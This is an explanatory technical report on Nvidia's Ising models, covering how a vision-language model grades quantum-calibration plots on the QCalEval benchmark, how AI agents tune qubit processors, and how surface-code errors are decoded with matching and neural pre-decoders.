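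In *RIZZ*, Goel, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a memory of its own earlier answers that had scored well. Its average over all six questions rose from 67.8 to 80.4, above the 74.7 of Ising Calibration 1. But the Oxford team ran the same 243 samples repeatedly, so although the answer key never appeared in a prompt, the memory could contain the model's own successful answers to the same questions. The gain would probably be smaller for a laboratory looking at a new plot, because the memory would hold no earlier answers about that plot.

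### How much of version 1.5 is Gemma

Nvidia announced that version 1.5 was 86.68% better than its predecessor at using examples, but the published scores, 44.5 and 81.2, give an improvement of about 83%. This improvement came with the new base model, Gemma 4 31B, which already scored 81.2 before Nvidia trained it.

Nvidia's training raised the model's parameter score by 8.1 points but lowered its score for scientific meaning by 8.9. The diagnosis score rose by 0.9 points, or about two answers out of 236. Version 1.5 is therefore slightly better for an agent that needs numbers and status codes, but Google's original would be better for a physicist who wants to know why a plot looks strange and has examples to show the model.

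The training clearly helps when the models are given no examples. Version 1.5 scores 74.5 over all six questions, against 68.8 for unmodified Gemma, with gains of 12 points on outcome and 14 on diagnosis. Version 1.5 is therefore most useful to a laboratory that has no archive yet, perhaps because it is starting up a new kind of chip. Version 1 scored about the same overall (74.7), but version 1.5 is better at parameters (68.4 against 62.5) and worse at fit reliability (86.4 against 90.5).

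Compressing the model to 4 bits removes much of the gain. *Ising Calibration 1.5 31B NVFP4*, a page from the hosting company FriendliAI, lists a zero-shot score of 71.0 for the compressed version. That is a loss of 3.5 points, more than the lead over Gemini that Nvidia advertised in April, though Nvidia described it as "only a small cost in accuracy". The outcome score drops from 66.3 to 57.6. On average, the compressed model is still 2.2 points ahead of full-size Gemma, and compressing Gemma would presumably lower its score too.

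Nvidia also wrote that version 1.5 outperforms all open models. On the zero-shot averages, this is true only if we exclude Ising Calibration 1, which is also open. When the models are given examples, version 1.5 ties with Gemma.

### Newer closed models

The July post calls the compressed version "comparable with leading closed models such as Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol", from Anthropic and OpenAI, but its text gives no scores for either. Nvidia's leaderboard, kept with the benchmark's scripts, lists the April models. These include Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, each the strongest closed model listed from its company. Scores for Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and later closed models do not appear to be public.

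*RiverONE* (Ma, Long and colleagues, 2026) adds scores for four general models that Nvidia's paper did not test. The strongest, GLM-5V-Turbo, has a zero-shot score of 57.7, and the other three are small open models that score below 43. These scores are weak evidence of how the best closed models would perform. OpenAI has described a different kind of test, in which a researcher had GPT-5.6 Sol run measurements on an uncalibrated six-qubit chip. This is closer to real work than answering questions about plots, but it provides no score to compare with Ising's.

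No published numbers therefore support the claim of parity with these models. General models have improved quickly, and in April the best of them scored about four points higher than version 1.5 later did with examples. Their successors are unlikely to score lower than version 1.5.

### Failures that look like successes

The models tend to mistake bad results for good ones. Across all the models, 60.7% of the samples whose right answer was "suboptimal parameters" were labelled "expected behaviour". On the diagnosis question, 85% of the errors were failures that a model reported as successes. A family has about four possible diagnoses on average, so a model that picked a wrong label at random for a failed experiment would choose "success" only about a third of the time.

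One sample comes from a readout test, which checks whether the electronics can tell a qubit in state 0 from one in state 1. The physicist prepares each state many times and plots the resulting signals in two panels, where they form clusters. If the preparation works, most points should move from one cluster to the other between panels. In this sample the split was 80/20 in one panel and 76/24 in the other, so the pulse meant to flip the qubit had almost no effect. GPT-5.4 described the clusters correctly but didn't compare the panels, and it reported success because both showed two distinct clusters.

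Faults of this kind are hard to spot because each part of the plot looks normal. Four models whose scores *QCalEval* breaks down by experiment family, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, got every resonator scan right, where a failed scan looks obviously empty. None of them got more than a third right on the Ramsey experiments that measure how long a qubit keeps its phase.

On the outcome question, every general model scored below 10% on 24 of the 87 scenario types, all of them cases where the experiment failed. The developers present this as a gap in the models' knowledge of the field, but some of it looks more like a disagreement about labels. Given the DRAG plot that was pure scatter, GPT-5.4 chose "suboptimal parameters" as the outcome. The answer key has "apparatus issue", so the answer scored zero, although the model had identified the poor signal. Ising's training data used the same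 four labels, so it could learn how the benchmark applies them. That may account for part of its 27-point gain on this question, and that part is useful mainly to laboratories that apply the labels the same way.

Even with this training, Ising Calibration 1 got 60 of the 243 diagnoses wrong, and version 1.5 did only slightly better. The 85% figure is not specific to Ising, so it does not show how many of those 60 were missed failures. A false alarm only leads to one repeated measurement. A missed failure is worse because it can put a bad setting into the control system, where later calibration steps will build on it.

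QCalEval deliberately contains more failures than successes. Most routine checks on a stable machine succeed, so a model biased towards reporting success could score higher there than on QCalEval while missing the same share of faults.

### A test written by the model's maker

The families have only two to 21 samples each, so a single plot moves the score by 50 points in the smallest ones. The developers caution against drawing conclusions about individual experiments. A laboratory that mainly works with neutral atoms would be relying on 30 samples spread over six families.

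About three quarters of the samples are simulated. The paper reports simulated and hardware results separately only for Rabi experiments, in which the physicist sweeps the strength of a pulse. Gemini 3.1 Pro diagnosed 91% of the 11 hardware samples correctly and 67% of the 21 simulated ones. Ising's base model did better on the simulated samples, with 52% correct against 36% on hardware. There are few plots, and the two sets may contain different mixes of faults, so these results don't establish that either kind is easier, but they suggest that scores on simulated plots may not carry over to hardware. Nvidia emphasises "real quantum computer outputs" in its April post but calls the benchmark synthetic in the documentation for version 1.5.

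Nvidia and its partners also chose the benchmark's experiments, faults, labels and question wording, then trained a model on synthetic plots that followed the same scheme. Even without the benchmark images in its training set, such a model will suit this test better than a test written by somebody else. The trade publication TechInformed noted at the launch that the calibration claims came with a new benchmark rather than an established industry standard.

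Nvidia says no standard benchmark existed, which seems a fair reason to create one, and it was sensible to ask hardware groups that produce calibration plots every day. The data and scoring scripts are public under permissive licences, so anyone can test another model or dispute an answer. The paper also reports unflattering results for Nvidia's own model, including its poor scores when given examples, which Nvidia could have left out.

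Because QCalEval is public, however, other developers can train on it. RiverONE, a model with 4.6 billion parameters from a Shanghai group, scored 72.5 without examples, just behind Ising Calibration 1. Ma and colleagues had used a larger model to write 4,326 new question-and-answer pairs about QCalEval's own images for their training data. They left out the original questions, but RiverONE was still trained on the images used to test it. It beat Ising on all four program-scored questions but scored only 41.0 on scientific meaning, compared with Ising's 64.7. A model that had learned to match these plots to labels without learning to explain them would score roughly this way. The same doubt will apply to scores from any model trained after April 2026 unless its developers can show that they excluded the benchmark.

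QCalEval also tests only one step of calibration. *Vibe Calibration* (2026), which describes an AI agent that started up a 112-qubit superconducting processor, notes that each question concerns a single experiment and that Ising Calibration 1 keeps no record of earlier ones. When a physicist tunes a processor, the last result determines the next measurement, and an early mistake can spoil an hour of later work. Nvidia leaves the work of linking one experiment to the next to the agent that calls the model.

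## How an AI agent tunes a processor, and the EeroQ and Conductor Quantum prototype

The agent that calls Ising Calibration is built around a language model that can plan, write code and call other software. In Nvidia's design, the agent sits between Ising and the laboratory's control software, which turns a request into pulses and records the results. Ising has no direct control over the hardware. According to Nvidia, it works only from the plot image, without the numbers behind it.

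Nvidia supplies a starting version of this agent, the Quantum Calibration Agent Blueprint, a script built on the NeMo Agent Toolkit, its software for connecting language models to tools. Nvidia's product page tells users to enter their experiment workflow and let the agent manage the vision-language model (VLM), so the physicist still supplies the overall plan. In July, Nvidia said the blueprint also supports models other than Ising, including large ones that run in the cloud. A laboratory with a good archive of solved plots could therefore use Gemini in the same loop.

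### Once round the loop

Suppose a physicist asks the agent to set a qubit's frequency correctly to within 0.01 MHz. The loop might then run as follows.

1. The agent chooses an experiment and its settings. It picks a Ramsey experiment, with the pulse 0.5 MHz below the estimated frequency and delays of up to 4 microseconds.
2. The control software plays the pulses many times at each delay, fits a curve to the results and draws the plot.
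3. The agent sends the plot to the VLM with some background text. The wave has completed only about two cycles, so the VLM answers "too few oscillations" and suggests a longer sweep.
4. The agent discards the fitted frequency, extends the delays to 20 microseconds and goes back to step 2.

The new plot has more than ten cycles, and the VLM classifies it as a success with a reliable fit. The agent takes the wave's frequency, 0.53 MHz, from the fitting program and raises its estimate of the qubit's frequency by 0.03 MHz. It then repeats the experiment to check that the wave oscillates at 0.50 MHz, stores the setting and moves on. According to Nvidia's launch post, the agent continues like this until the processor's operation "falls within desired specifications".

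A well-designed agent also needs a way to return to earlier steps. If a step keeps failing, the cause may be a setting the agent accepted an hour ago.

### How a wrong "success" spreads

*Case Study* (Yankelevich, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the order of work on the six-qubit chip at MIT that GPT-5.6 Sol helped to measure. The work starts with the resonator, a small circuit beside each qubit whose response reveals the qubit's state. The resonator's frequency and the best signal power define the readout pulse, which later measurements rely on. The next steps are to find the qubit's own frequency and then the pulse strength that flips it. The flip pulse prepares state 1 for the readout and lifetime tests. Because later steps rely on earlier ones, a mistake near the start affects everything after it.

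The mistake does not always show up in later plots. A superconducting qubit has energy levels above 1, and a strong signal can lift it from 0 to 2 by delivering two photons at once, which adds an extra peak to the search for the qubit's frequency. On the first MIT qubit, the true peak was at 3.803 GHz and the two-photon peak at 3.727 GHz. An agent that chose the wrong peak would still have a clean plot and a good fit. It could then tune a pulse that moves the qubit between 0 and 2, and see a normal-looking oscillation, two distinct clusters in the readout test and a smooth decay. A VLM could reasonably call every one of these plots a success.

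Comparing the oscillation at two signal strengths is a better check than any single picture, because doubling the strength doubles the speed of a one-photon oscillation but quadruples that of a two-photon one. At this stage, the agent in *Vibe Calibration* tests whether the speed roughly doubles, and it returns to the frequency search if the result is inconsistent with a transition from 0 to 1. It also stores a new setting only if the fit passes numerical limits, such as an R² above 0.9, which means the fitted curve explains more than 90% of the variation in the data. The R² limit alone would not catch the two-photon peak.

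The MIT agent did accept a bad result while tracing how the frequency of a tunable qubit changes with magnetic flux. It scanned around the frequency it expected and judged the scan acceptable, although at larger flux values the qubit had probably moved outside the scanned range. A researcher pointed out the problem, and the agent then found the qubit by searching more widely. It later supervised an overnight run of 200 measurements across a range of flux values. If it had relied on the bad scan, it might have spent part of the night looking for the qubit at the wrong frequencies.

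Even a small error rate adds up over a chain like this. Suppose 10% of experiments fail and the VLM, which tends to mistake failures for successes, passes 30% of those. Then 3% of steps would leave a bad setting behind, and after six dependent steps about 17% of qubits would have at least one bad setting. These rates are illustrative, but they show why an agent needs independent checks and a way to undo its work.

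One such check is to have human experts validate the outputs, which Nvidia advised again when it released version 1.5. In its documentation for version 1, Nvidia also warns that the model may misclassify rare or ambiguous results. This advice is hard to reconcile with the "minimal human oversight" of the launch post, or with the "fully automated" calibration in the July post's title. If a large chip produces 3,000 plots and an expert spends 30 seconds on each, checking them would take 25 hours. Laboratories will presumably let the agent act alone where a mistake is easy to reverse, and have people check the rest.

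Software can take over some of the checking. According to Quantum Computing Report's *Q-CTRL Integrates NVIDIA Ising to Scale Physics-Informed Quantum Autonomy*, Q-CTRL uses Ising to interpret measurements but limits the resulting decisions with fixed rules from physics and control theory.

### The forerunner: k-agents

Before Ising existed, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran this loop on a superconducting processor using a system called k-agents, which they described in *Automating quantum computing laboratory experiments with an agent-based AI framework*. Shuxiang Cao, who led the work at Oxford, has since joined Nvidia and is the first author of *QCalEval*.

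The "k" stands for knowledge. A laboratory's procedures are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and little of this appears in a language model's training data. Cao and colleagues therefore wrote the knowledge into a set of specialised agents. Translation agents turn an English instruction into code for a particular experiment or into a multi-step procedure. Inspection agents check the resulting plots against written criteria and example images. An execution agent coordinates the others.

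The execution agent first breaks a procedure into stages. Each stage has one instruction and a rule, written in ordinary language, for choosing the next stage based on the result. This structure, called a state machine, lets the agent make each decision without rereading the experiment's whole history, which matters because language models tend to perform worse as their prompts get longer.

In preliminary tests, the best version translated instructions into the right code 97% of the time. The inspection agents worked best when their prompts included example plots. Ising Calibration 1 gets worse when given examples, so it would have been a poor fit for this design. Version 1.5 would be a much better fit.

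The hardware tests used three neighbouring qubits on a 16-qubit chip. In the first test, the researchers deliberately made one qubit's settings slightly wrong and gave the agent a document describing the usual calibration procedure. The agent corrected the frequency, the pulse strength and the DRAG setting, then ran a benchmark to confirm that the operations worked. Its first Ramsey plot had too few oscillations, so it repeated the experiment with longer delays.

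In a harder task, the agent had to find settings for a two-qubit operation by choosing the frequency and strength of a signal that makes two qubits influence each other without accidentally exciting either. The researchers gave it their own rules of thumb, such as increasing the strength after a success and moving away from the qubit's own frequency after a failure. They limited it to three hours, 100 experiments and 20 frequencies. It found a good combination at 4,726 MHz, for less than $5 in language-model fees. The agent then used the calibrated operations to entangle all three qubits and measure the quality of the resulting state.

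This is good evidence that an agent can do real calibration work, including a search with no fixed recipe, but not that it works faster than people. Cao and colleagues report that the models took longer than people to inspect a plot but wrote code faster, so overall efficiency was comparable. They also note that the system needs clean code and well-organised documents, which many laboratories would have to prepare first.

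### The EeroQ and Conductor Quantum prototype

On the day Nvidia launched Ising, two Nvidia partners, EeroQ and Conductor Quantum, announced a working prototype of an autonomous quantum laboratory. EeroQ, a Chicago company, supplied the chip, and Conductor Quantum supplied the software that connected the chip to the AI.

EeroQ builds its qubits from electrons on liquid helium. An electron is weakly attracted to the liquid but cannot easily enter it, so it hovers about ten nanometres above the surface, in a vacuum and away from the material defects that disturb qubits in solid chips. Electrodes beneath the helium hold the electron and move it around. *Floating electrons on a sea of helium* explains that EeroQ plans to store the qubit in the electron's spin, a quantum property that makes the electron act like a tiny magnet. Live in the Future's *A 16-Person Startup Just Proved the Seventh Way*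 reports that EeroQ has demonstrated a physical qubit of this type in a *Nature Physics* paper.

The April prototype dealt with an earlier stage, getting electrons to the right place and confirming they are there. It used the Sommer-Tanner method, named after two physicists who studied electrons on helium in the early 1970s. An oscillating voltage on one electrode pushes electrons back and forth, and their movement produces a tiny electrical signal on another electrode. If there are no electrons, or if a voltage barrier stops them from moving, the signal disappears. Physicists can therefore vary the electrode voltages and see from the signal which settings trap electrons and which let them pass.

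According to EeroQ and Conductor Quantum's *EeroQ and Conductor Demonstrate Autonomous Future of Quantum Computing Labs* (2026), a person typed one request in plain English, and the system ran the experiment several times on a real chip with different settings. Conductor Quantum's *The autonomous quantum lab* adds that the agent controlled the electrode voltages while measuring the signals, plotted the data as they arrived, and used the signals to decide whether it had trapped electrons. Conductor says the agent did all this without human intervention, though people had presumably cooled the chip, added the helium and connected the instruments beforehand.

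Ising's contribution is much less clear. The system combined Ising with Conductor's own AI models and its control toolkit, and the companies attribute the actions to "the agent" or "the setup" without specifying which component did what. Ising's usual role is to assess plots. Conductor's programming interface for the model, now marked as deprecated, took a plot and an optional question and returned a written assessment. Ising's training also included an experiment with electrons on helium. Ising most likely assessed the plots, while Conductor's models and code interpreted the request, set the voltages and ran the measurements, but neither company has confirmed this.

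The companies report no running time, success rate or comparison with a physicist or an ordinary script. A script can also sweep voltages and plot a signal, so the new part is that the system did it from a plain-English request. Conductor calls the demonstration "autonomous", a level at which an agent designs experiments, debugs failures and tries again. But the companies describe a known protocol with varying settings, and they give no example of the agent diagnosing a fault. The press release describes debugging as something these laboratories "will have the ability" to do. Conductor also calls the system a proof of concept, which seems right.

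Conductor is also more cautious about agents than the announcement might suggest. It argues that calibration should start with fixed routines, in which each step runs a measurement, evaluates the result and leads to the next. These routines are fast, and their failures are easy to locate. An agent becomes useful when a routine fails and somebody has to work out whether the fault is in the procedure, the wiring or the chip.

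### The evidence for "days to hours"

Nvidia does not appear to have published any measurement behind its claim that agents using Ising cut calibration from days to hours. Its technical launch post explains the loop but does not say how long it takes on a processor. *QCalEval* scores answers to questions about plots, not calibration time. The July post on version 1.5 reports no hardware run. Even a running time for the EeroQ prototype would not test the claim, because the prototype did not tune a qubit's operations.

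The only trial of Ising with a reported figure for time comes from Aegiq, a British company that builds quantum computers using photons (particles of light). *Aegiq Uses NVIDIA Ising AI for Photonic Quantum Computer Calibration* (Ur Rehman, 2026) reproduces the company's account. Aegiq used Ising to tune the quantum dots that emit photons in Artemis, its machine at the UK's National Quantum Computing Centre. The agent adjusted settings such as laser power and wavelength to balance the brightness of the source against the quality of its photons, while separate software limited the values it could choose. The model ran on a DGX Spark and needed no further training.

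Aegiq says this cut weekly engineering time by a factor of three and let non-specialists do the calibration. The result is useful if it holds up, particularly for a type of hardware that Ising's benchmark does not cover. But the company doesn't give the hours before or after, and the figure is for staff time, so the calibration itself may take as long as before.

Better timing data exist for an agent that did not use Ising. In *Vibe Calibration*, researchers at the Beijing Academy of Quantum Information Sciences and other Chinese institutions report that their agent calibrated 108 of the 112 qubits on a superconducting processor in 4.7 hours, including time for somebody to reconnect cables. They estimate that an expert would need 18 to 24 hours, or two to three working days. This is the closest published result to "days to hours", although the expert's time is only an estimate.

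The agent's tuning was also less precise. These qubits hold their phase best at a particular magnetic setting, which the expert found for each qubit but the agent only approached. As a result, the qubits kept their phase for a median of 7.9 microseconds under the agent's settings, compared with 14.4 under the expert's. Part of the speed-up may therefore come from skipping the slow step of finding the exact setting. The work covered only single qubits and left two-qubit operations, which are harder to tune, for later.

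The same researchers also compared the agent with the expert on 16 of the qubits, using the same sequence of steps for both. The agent took 0.6 hours and the expert 3.8, about six times as long. Their results agreed on 14 of the qubits, and there was no significant difference in how long the qubits kept their states or phases. This is stronger evidence than the full-chip estimate because the researchers timed both the agent and the expert, though they tested only one expert.

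The Beijing result provides little evidence about Ising, however. The agent used a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 that the researchers had fine-tuned on records of supervised calibration runs, along with detailed procedures drawn from experts. It mostly accepted or rejected results using numerical tests on the data. The speed therefore came from an agent with good procedures, and a model that reads plots may not have been necessary.

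In the MIT trial, researchers had to step in to improve only four of 40 measurements on four fixed-frequency qubits. But Yankelevich and colleagues say that, anecdotally, agents take longer than experienced researchers, who need about a day for a set of such qubits and about a week for tunable ones. Agents sometimes pursue the wrong explanation or miss an obvious physical cause. Measurements can also take several minutes each, and on this chip they ran one after another, so faster reasoning could not remove most of the wait.

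The MIT group gained time away from the laboratory because the agent could work overnight. Working overnight can also shorten a calibration considerably, even if the agent is no faster at any single step. A job that needs 24 hours of measurement takes a person three eight-hour days, but an agent can finish it in one day and night.

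## How errors in the surface code are decoded, and why speed matters

The two Ising decoders from April work on the surface code. The code's checks involve only neighbouring qubits on a flat chip, which suits superconducting hardware. Its threshold is also fairly high. Nvidia's paper on the decoders, *Fast and accurate AI-based pre-decoders for surface codes* (Chamberland, Olle and colleagues, 2026), puts it at a physical error rate of about 0.7%.

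### A patch of 49 qubits

A surface code of distance 5 stores one logical qubit in a five-by-five grid of data qubits, with 24 check qubits among them. Twelve of the check qubits test for flips between 0 and 1, and the other twelve test for phase errors. Each check covers a square of four data qubits, or a pair at the edge of the grid.

A flip check measures whether an even or odd number of its data qubits are in state 1. If one of them flips, the result changes. A phase check makes the equivalent comparison for phases. Each kind of check detects only its own type of error, so the code needs both. Physicists call a flip an X error, a phase error a Z error, and both at once a Y error.

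To run a check, the hardware resets the check qubit, couples it to its data qubits one after another, and measures it. All 24 checks run together in a cycle called a round. A round lasts 1.4 microseconds in an example from *Techniques for combining fast local decoders with global decoders under circuit-level noise* (Chamberland, Goncalves and colleagues, 2022), with 100 nanoseconds for each of the four coupling gates and one microsecond for measurement and reset together.

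A patch of distance d has d² data qubits and d² − 1 checks. In the distance-5 patch, flipping five data qubits in a line from one edge to the opposite edge changes the logical qubit without changing any check, because every flip check along the line covers two of the flipped qubits.

### Changes between rounds

Repeating the checks helps distinguish a faulty measurement from an error on a data qubit. If a check reads 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 over six rounds, a data qubit probably flipped before the third round and stayed flipped. If the check reads 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 instead, the third measurement was probably wrong.

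Decoders therefore work with changes in the outcomes. A detection event occurs when a check's outcome differs from its outcome in the previous round:

dᵢ,ₖ = sᵢ,ₖ ⊕ sᵢ,ₖ₋₁

Here sᵢ,ₖ is the outcome of check i in round k, and ⊕ gives 1 if the two outcomes differ and 0 if they match. The first sequence above contains one detection event and the second contains two. Where and when the events occur gives a clue to what went wrong.

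| What went wrong | Typical detection events | Name |
|---|---|---|
| A data qubit inside the patch | Two neighbouring checks in the same round | Spacelike |
| A check's measurement | The same check in two consecutive rounds | Timelike |
| A data qubit, partway through a round | Two neighbouring checks in consecutive rounds | Diagonal |
| A data qubit at the edge of the patch | One check | Boundary |

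Several errors in a row form a chain. Only the ends of the chain produce detection events, because each check in between flips twice, returning to its original value. The decoder has to infer the whole chain from its ends, and usually more than one chain fits them.

### Matching detection events

The most widely used method is minimum-weight perfect matching. It represents every possible detection event as a point and every possible error as a line joining two points, or joining one point to the edge of the patch. Each line has a weight based on the probability p of that error:

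w = ln((1 − p)/p)

Rare errors have large weights. The decoder looks for the set of lines with the smallest total weight that accounts for all the detection events. If errors are independent, this is the most probable set of errors.

In a line of five data qubits across the patch, with four flip checks between them, detection events at the first and last checks could come from flips of the three middle qubits or of the two outer ones. If each flip has a probability of 0.001, its weight is about 6.9. The three-flip explanation then weighs 20.7 and the two-flip explanation 13.8, so the two-flip explanation is about a thousand times more likely. Matching selects it and is nearly always right. But if the three middle qubits did flip, "correcting" the outer two completes the line of five flips and changes the logical qubit. A distance-5 code can therefore recover from any two errors, but three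 in the wrong places can cause a logical error.

The weights come from a noise model, an estimate of how often each operation fails. If measurements fail more often than data qubits, timelike errors should have smaller weights, so that matching selects measurement errors more readily. When the hardware drifts, an old noise model leads to worse corrections.

*Sparse Blossom* (Higgott and Gidney, 2023) describes the matching algorithm in the second version of PyMatching, which Nvidia uses as its baseline. The program grows a region around each detection event, expanding all the regions along the lines at the same rate. When two regions meet, it pairs their events and stops growing both regions. If a third region runs into a pair, the program may have to split the pair and match its members differently. Most regions meet a partner nearby, so the program never has to calculate the distances between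 all the events. It usually outputs only whether the errors have flipped the logical result.

### Uncorrelated and correlated matching

According to PyMatching's documentation, the method assumes that errors are independent and that each causes one or two detection events. Y errors break this assumption because a Y error on a data qubit inside the patch can set off two flip checks and two phase checks. Standard, "uncorrelated" matching treats the two pairs as unrelated errors in separate problems.

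This wastes information. Suppose X, Y and Z errors on a qubit each have a probability of 0.1%. Either Y or Z causes a phase error, so the chance of one is 0.2%, which gives a weight of 6.2. If the decoder has already identified a bit flip on that qubit, the error was either X or Y, so the chance of a phase error is 50% and the weight is zero.

Correlated matching, as described in *Efficient near-optimal decoding of the surface code through ensembling* (2024), matches the flip and phase problems separately, lowers the weights of errors that the first results make more likely, and then matches again. The idea goes back at least to *Optimal complexity correction of correlated errors in the surface code* (2013). It usually gives a lower logical error rate, but the second pass takes extra time, and a mistake in the first pass can cause another in the second. Comparisons with PyMatching therefore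 need to specify whether it used correlated matching.

### How a slow decoder stalls the computer

Software can usually account for errors by recording them and reinterpreting later measurements, without sending a corrective pulse to the qubits. For many operations, the decoding could therefore wait until the program has finished.

The main exception is the T gate, an operation a program needs to do anything a conventional computer could not easily simulate. As Skoric, Browne and colleagues (2022) explain in *Parallel window decoding enables scalable fault tolerant quantum computation*, a T gate is usually performed by measuring a logical qubit, then using the result to decide whether to apply a further operation. That result is reliable only after decoding. While the computer waits, it has to keep running checks to protect its qubits, and these checks produce more data to decode.

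Suppose a round takes 1 microsecond to measure and 1.5 microseconds to decode, and 20 rounds have built up before the first T gate. Decoding them delays the gate by 30 microseconds, during which the hardware produces 30 more rounds. Decoding those delays the second T gate by 45 microseconds, and each later wait is 1.5 times as long as the one before. The wait is about 0.07 seconds at the 20th T gate, three and a half hours at the 50th, and about 250,000 years at the 100th. This simplified calculation leaves out the rounds measured between gates, which would make the waits longer.

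In *Quantum Error Correction for Quantum Memories* (2013), the physicist Barbara Terhal argued that a decoder that can't keep up with incoming data delays a computation more with each successive T gate. If data arrive f times as fast as the decoder can process them, and f is greater than 1, the computation's running time grows at least in proportion to fᵏ, where k is the number of T gates in sequence. If f is below 1, the backlog clears.

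Decoders are expected to take about one microsecond per round because superconducting processors can complete a round in roughly that time. *GARI++* (November 2026) still used this as the standard time limit for those processors. Chamberland and Olle's group apply it to "many hardware platforms", though processors based on ions and neutral atoms generally have slower rounds, which give the decoder more time.

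The target is for throughput, the rate at which the decoder processes rounds. Nvidia's figure of around 10 microseconds for real-time decoding is for latency, the delay before the decoder delivers an answer. The two can be very different. *Scaling classical hardware for accurate real-time quantum error correction* (2026) describes a hardware decoder that processes a round every 0.49 microseconds but has a latency of 13 microseconds.

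### Decoding in parallel blocks

A decoder that works during a computation has to divide the stream of rounds into blocks. A detection event in the newest rounds may belong to a pair whose other half has not happened yet. In sliding-window decoding, the decoder therefore processes two stretches of about d rounds together but makes final decisions only about the older one. The newer stretch is a buffer, which the decoder processes again with newer data. If a chain crosses the boundary between the stretches, the decoder marks the crossing with an artificial detection event so that it can finish the chain in the next block.

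Each block depends on the one before, so one slow block delays everything after it. Larger codes take longer to decode, but each round of measurements takes no longer, so at some code distance the decoder must fall behind. Skoric and his co-authors at Riverlane, a British company that makes error-correction technology, concluded that the leading proposal for large quantum computers was therefore "not scalable".

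Skoric and colleagues solved this by decoding separate blocks at the same time. Each block is 3d rounds long, including a buffer on both sides, and the decoder keeps only its decisions for the middle third. A second set of blocks, also decoded in parallel, then fills the gaps. In simulations, this caused no noticeable loss of accuracy, and 16 parallel processes made decoding more than ten times as fast.

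The number of processors needed to keep up is

N ≥ 2T / ((n_c + n_w) t)

where T is the time to decode a block, n_c the number of rounds settled in each first-stage block, n_w the total length of a block and t the time to measure a round. For a distance-21 code, n_c is 21 and n_w is 63. If the decoder needs 10 microseconds per round, ten times the target, a block takes 630 microseconds and 15 processors are enough to prevent a backlog.

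Parallel decoding solves the throughput problem, but each T gate must still wait for two stages of decoding, or about 1.26 milliseconds here. A program with a million T gates in sequence would spend 21 minutes waiting. The wait no longer grows exponentially, but it is much longer than the gates themselves would take, so a faster decoder still makes the whole computer faster. *Predictive Window Decoding for Fault-Tolerant Quantum Programs* (2024) reduces the wait by predicting the results of some blocks so that decoding of their neighbours can start early. Its simulated programs ran 40% faster than with earlier methods, measured by total running time.

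Spare qubits can also compensate for the delay. Skoric's group give the example of a program with 100 logical qubits in which slow decoding would make each step ten times as long. With nine extra logical qubits, the program could move on to the next T gate before the decoder finishes processing earlier results.

The decoder may also have to divide the patch into blocks in space. One way to perform an operation between logical qubits is to merge their patches temporarily, and according to Chamberland and colleagues, a merged patch can have an effective distance well above 100. They recommend a decoder that can work on separate areas at once, which a network that corrects only local errors can do.

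### Why fewer detection events mean faster decoding

The amount of work for a matching decoder depends on the syndrome density s, the share of checks that produce a detection event:

s = (number of detection events) / (number of rounds × (d² − 1))

Five rounds of the distance-5 patch contain 120 check outcomes, so six detection events give a density of 5%. According to Chamberland's group, the computation needed for matching grows as the cube of this density. Halving the density would then cut the computation to an eighth, and a tenfold reduction would cut it to a thousandth. This is the reason to run a neural network before PyMatching to remove the easy errors.

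But Higgott and Gidney found that in practice, well below the threshold, PyMatching's running time is almost proportional to the size of the problem rather than to its cube. Errors are then rare enough to form small, separate clusters that are quick to match, so removing half the errors should save roughly half the time. As the physical error rate approaches the threshold, the clusters grow and merge, and removing half the errors could save more than half the time.

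At a physical error rate of 0.1%, Higgott and Gidney's program PyMatching can meet the microsecond target without a pre-decoder. On one core of an Apple laptop processor, it did so at distance 17 but took 3.5 microseconds per round at distance 29. A pre-decoder is therefore most useful for large codes or noisy hardware.

### How accurate a decoder has to be

A quick but less accurate decoder may require a larger code to compensate. Chamberland and colleagues estimate how much accuracy they can give up by fitting a formula to simulated results from uncorrelated PyMatching:

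LER ≈ 0.01938 d (116.95 p)^((d+1)/2)

LER is the logical error rate, and p sets how often each operation in the simulated circuit fails. The exponent (d + 1)/2 is the smallest number of errors that can make matching fail, which is three for the distance-5 patch.

Their example uses p = 0.001 and a target of 10⁻¹⁰, which they consider suitable for a moderate-sized algorithm. The expression in brackets is then about 0.117. The table also gives the number of physical qubits per logical qubit, which is 2d² − 1.

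| Distance | Logical error rate | Physical qubits | Meets the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 721 | No |
| 21 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 881 | Yes |
| 23 | 2.9 × 10⁻¹² | 1,057 | Yes |

The distance-21 code beats the target by a factor of 4.39. A decoder could therefore make up to 4.39 times as many logical errors as PyMatching before the machine needed distance 23 and 20% more qubits. Chamberland and colleagues conclude that trading a little accuracy for speed is worthwhile for most algorithms.

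That margin depends on the target. If the target were 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹, PyMatching would still meet it at distance 21, but a decoder only 10% worse would not. Better accuracy can also save qubits. In the original example, a decoder with 1.8 times fewer logical errors than PyMatching would meet the target at distance 19 instead of 21.

The physical error rate matters much more than either adjustment. At p = 0.006, the rate at which Nvidia trained its decoders, the expression in brackets is 0.70, so each increase in distance lowers the logical error rate far less. If the formula holds that far, reaching 10⁻¹⁰ would take a distance of about 135 and more than 36,000 physical qubits per logical qubit.

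## How the Ising pre-decoder works

Most errors in a surface code are isolated, so the only detection events near them are the ones they caused. The Ising pre-decoder, a small neural network, corrects these errors without considering the whole patch and leaves the rest to a global decoder such as PyMatching.

### One block of data

For example, one row of a distance-5 patch has data qubits 1 to 5, with flip checks A, B, C and D between neighbours. Over five rounds, check D gives a wrong reading in round 1, qubit 2 flips in round 3, and qubit 5 flips in round 5. The decoder receives only the detection events, and the network assigns a probability to every error that could have caused them. The probabilities here are illustrative.

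| Detection events | Network's best explanation | Probability | Events left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| D in rounds 1 and 2 | Check D misread in round 1 | 95% | None |
| A and B in round 3 | Qubit 2 flipped in round 3 | 97% | None |
| D in round 5 | Qubit 5 flipped in round 5 | 45% | D in round 5 |

The network's prediction for the last event is uncertain because the event is in the newest round, and a misread check would look the same until the next round arrived.

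Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *QuantiSpect*, which describes a smaller network for the same pipeline, set out what happens next. The software accepts every correction with a probability above 0.5, works out which detection events those corrections explain, and removes them:

rᵢ,ₖ = dᵢ,ₖ ⊕ cᵢ,ₖ ⊕ mᵢ,ₖ ⊕ mᵢ,ₖ₋₁

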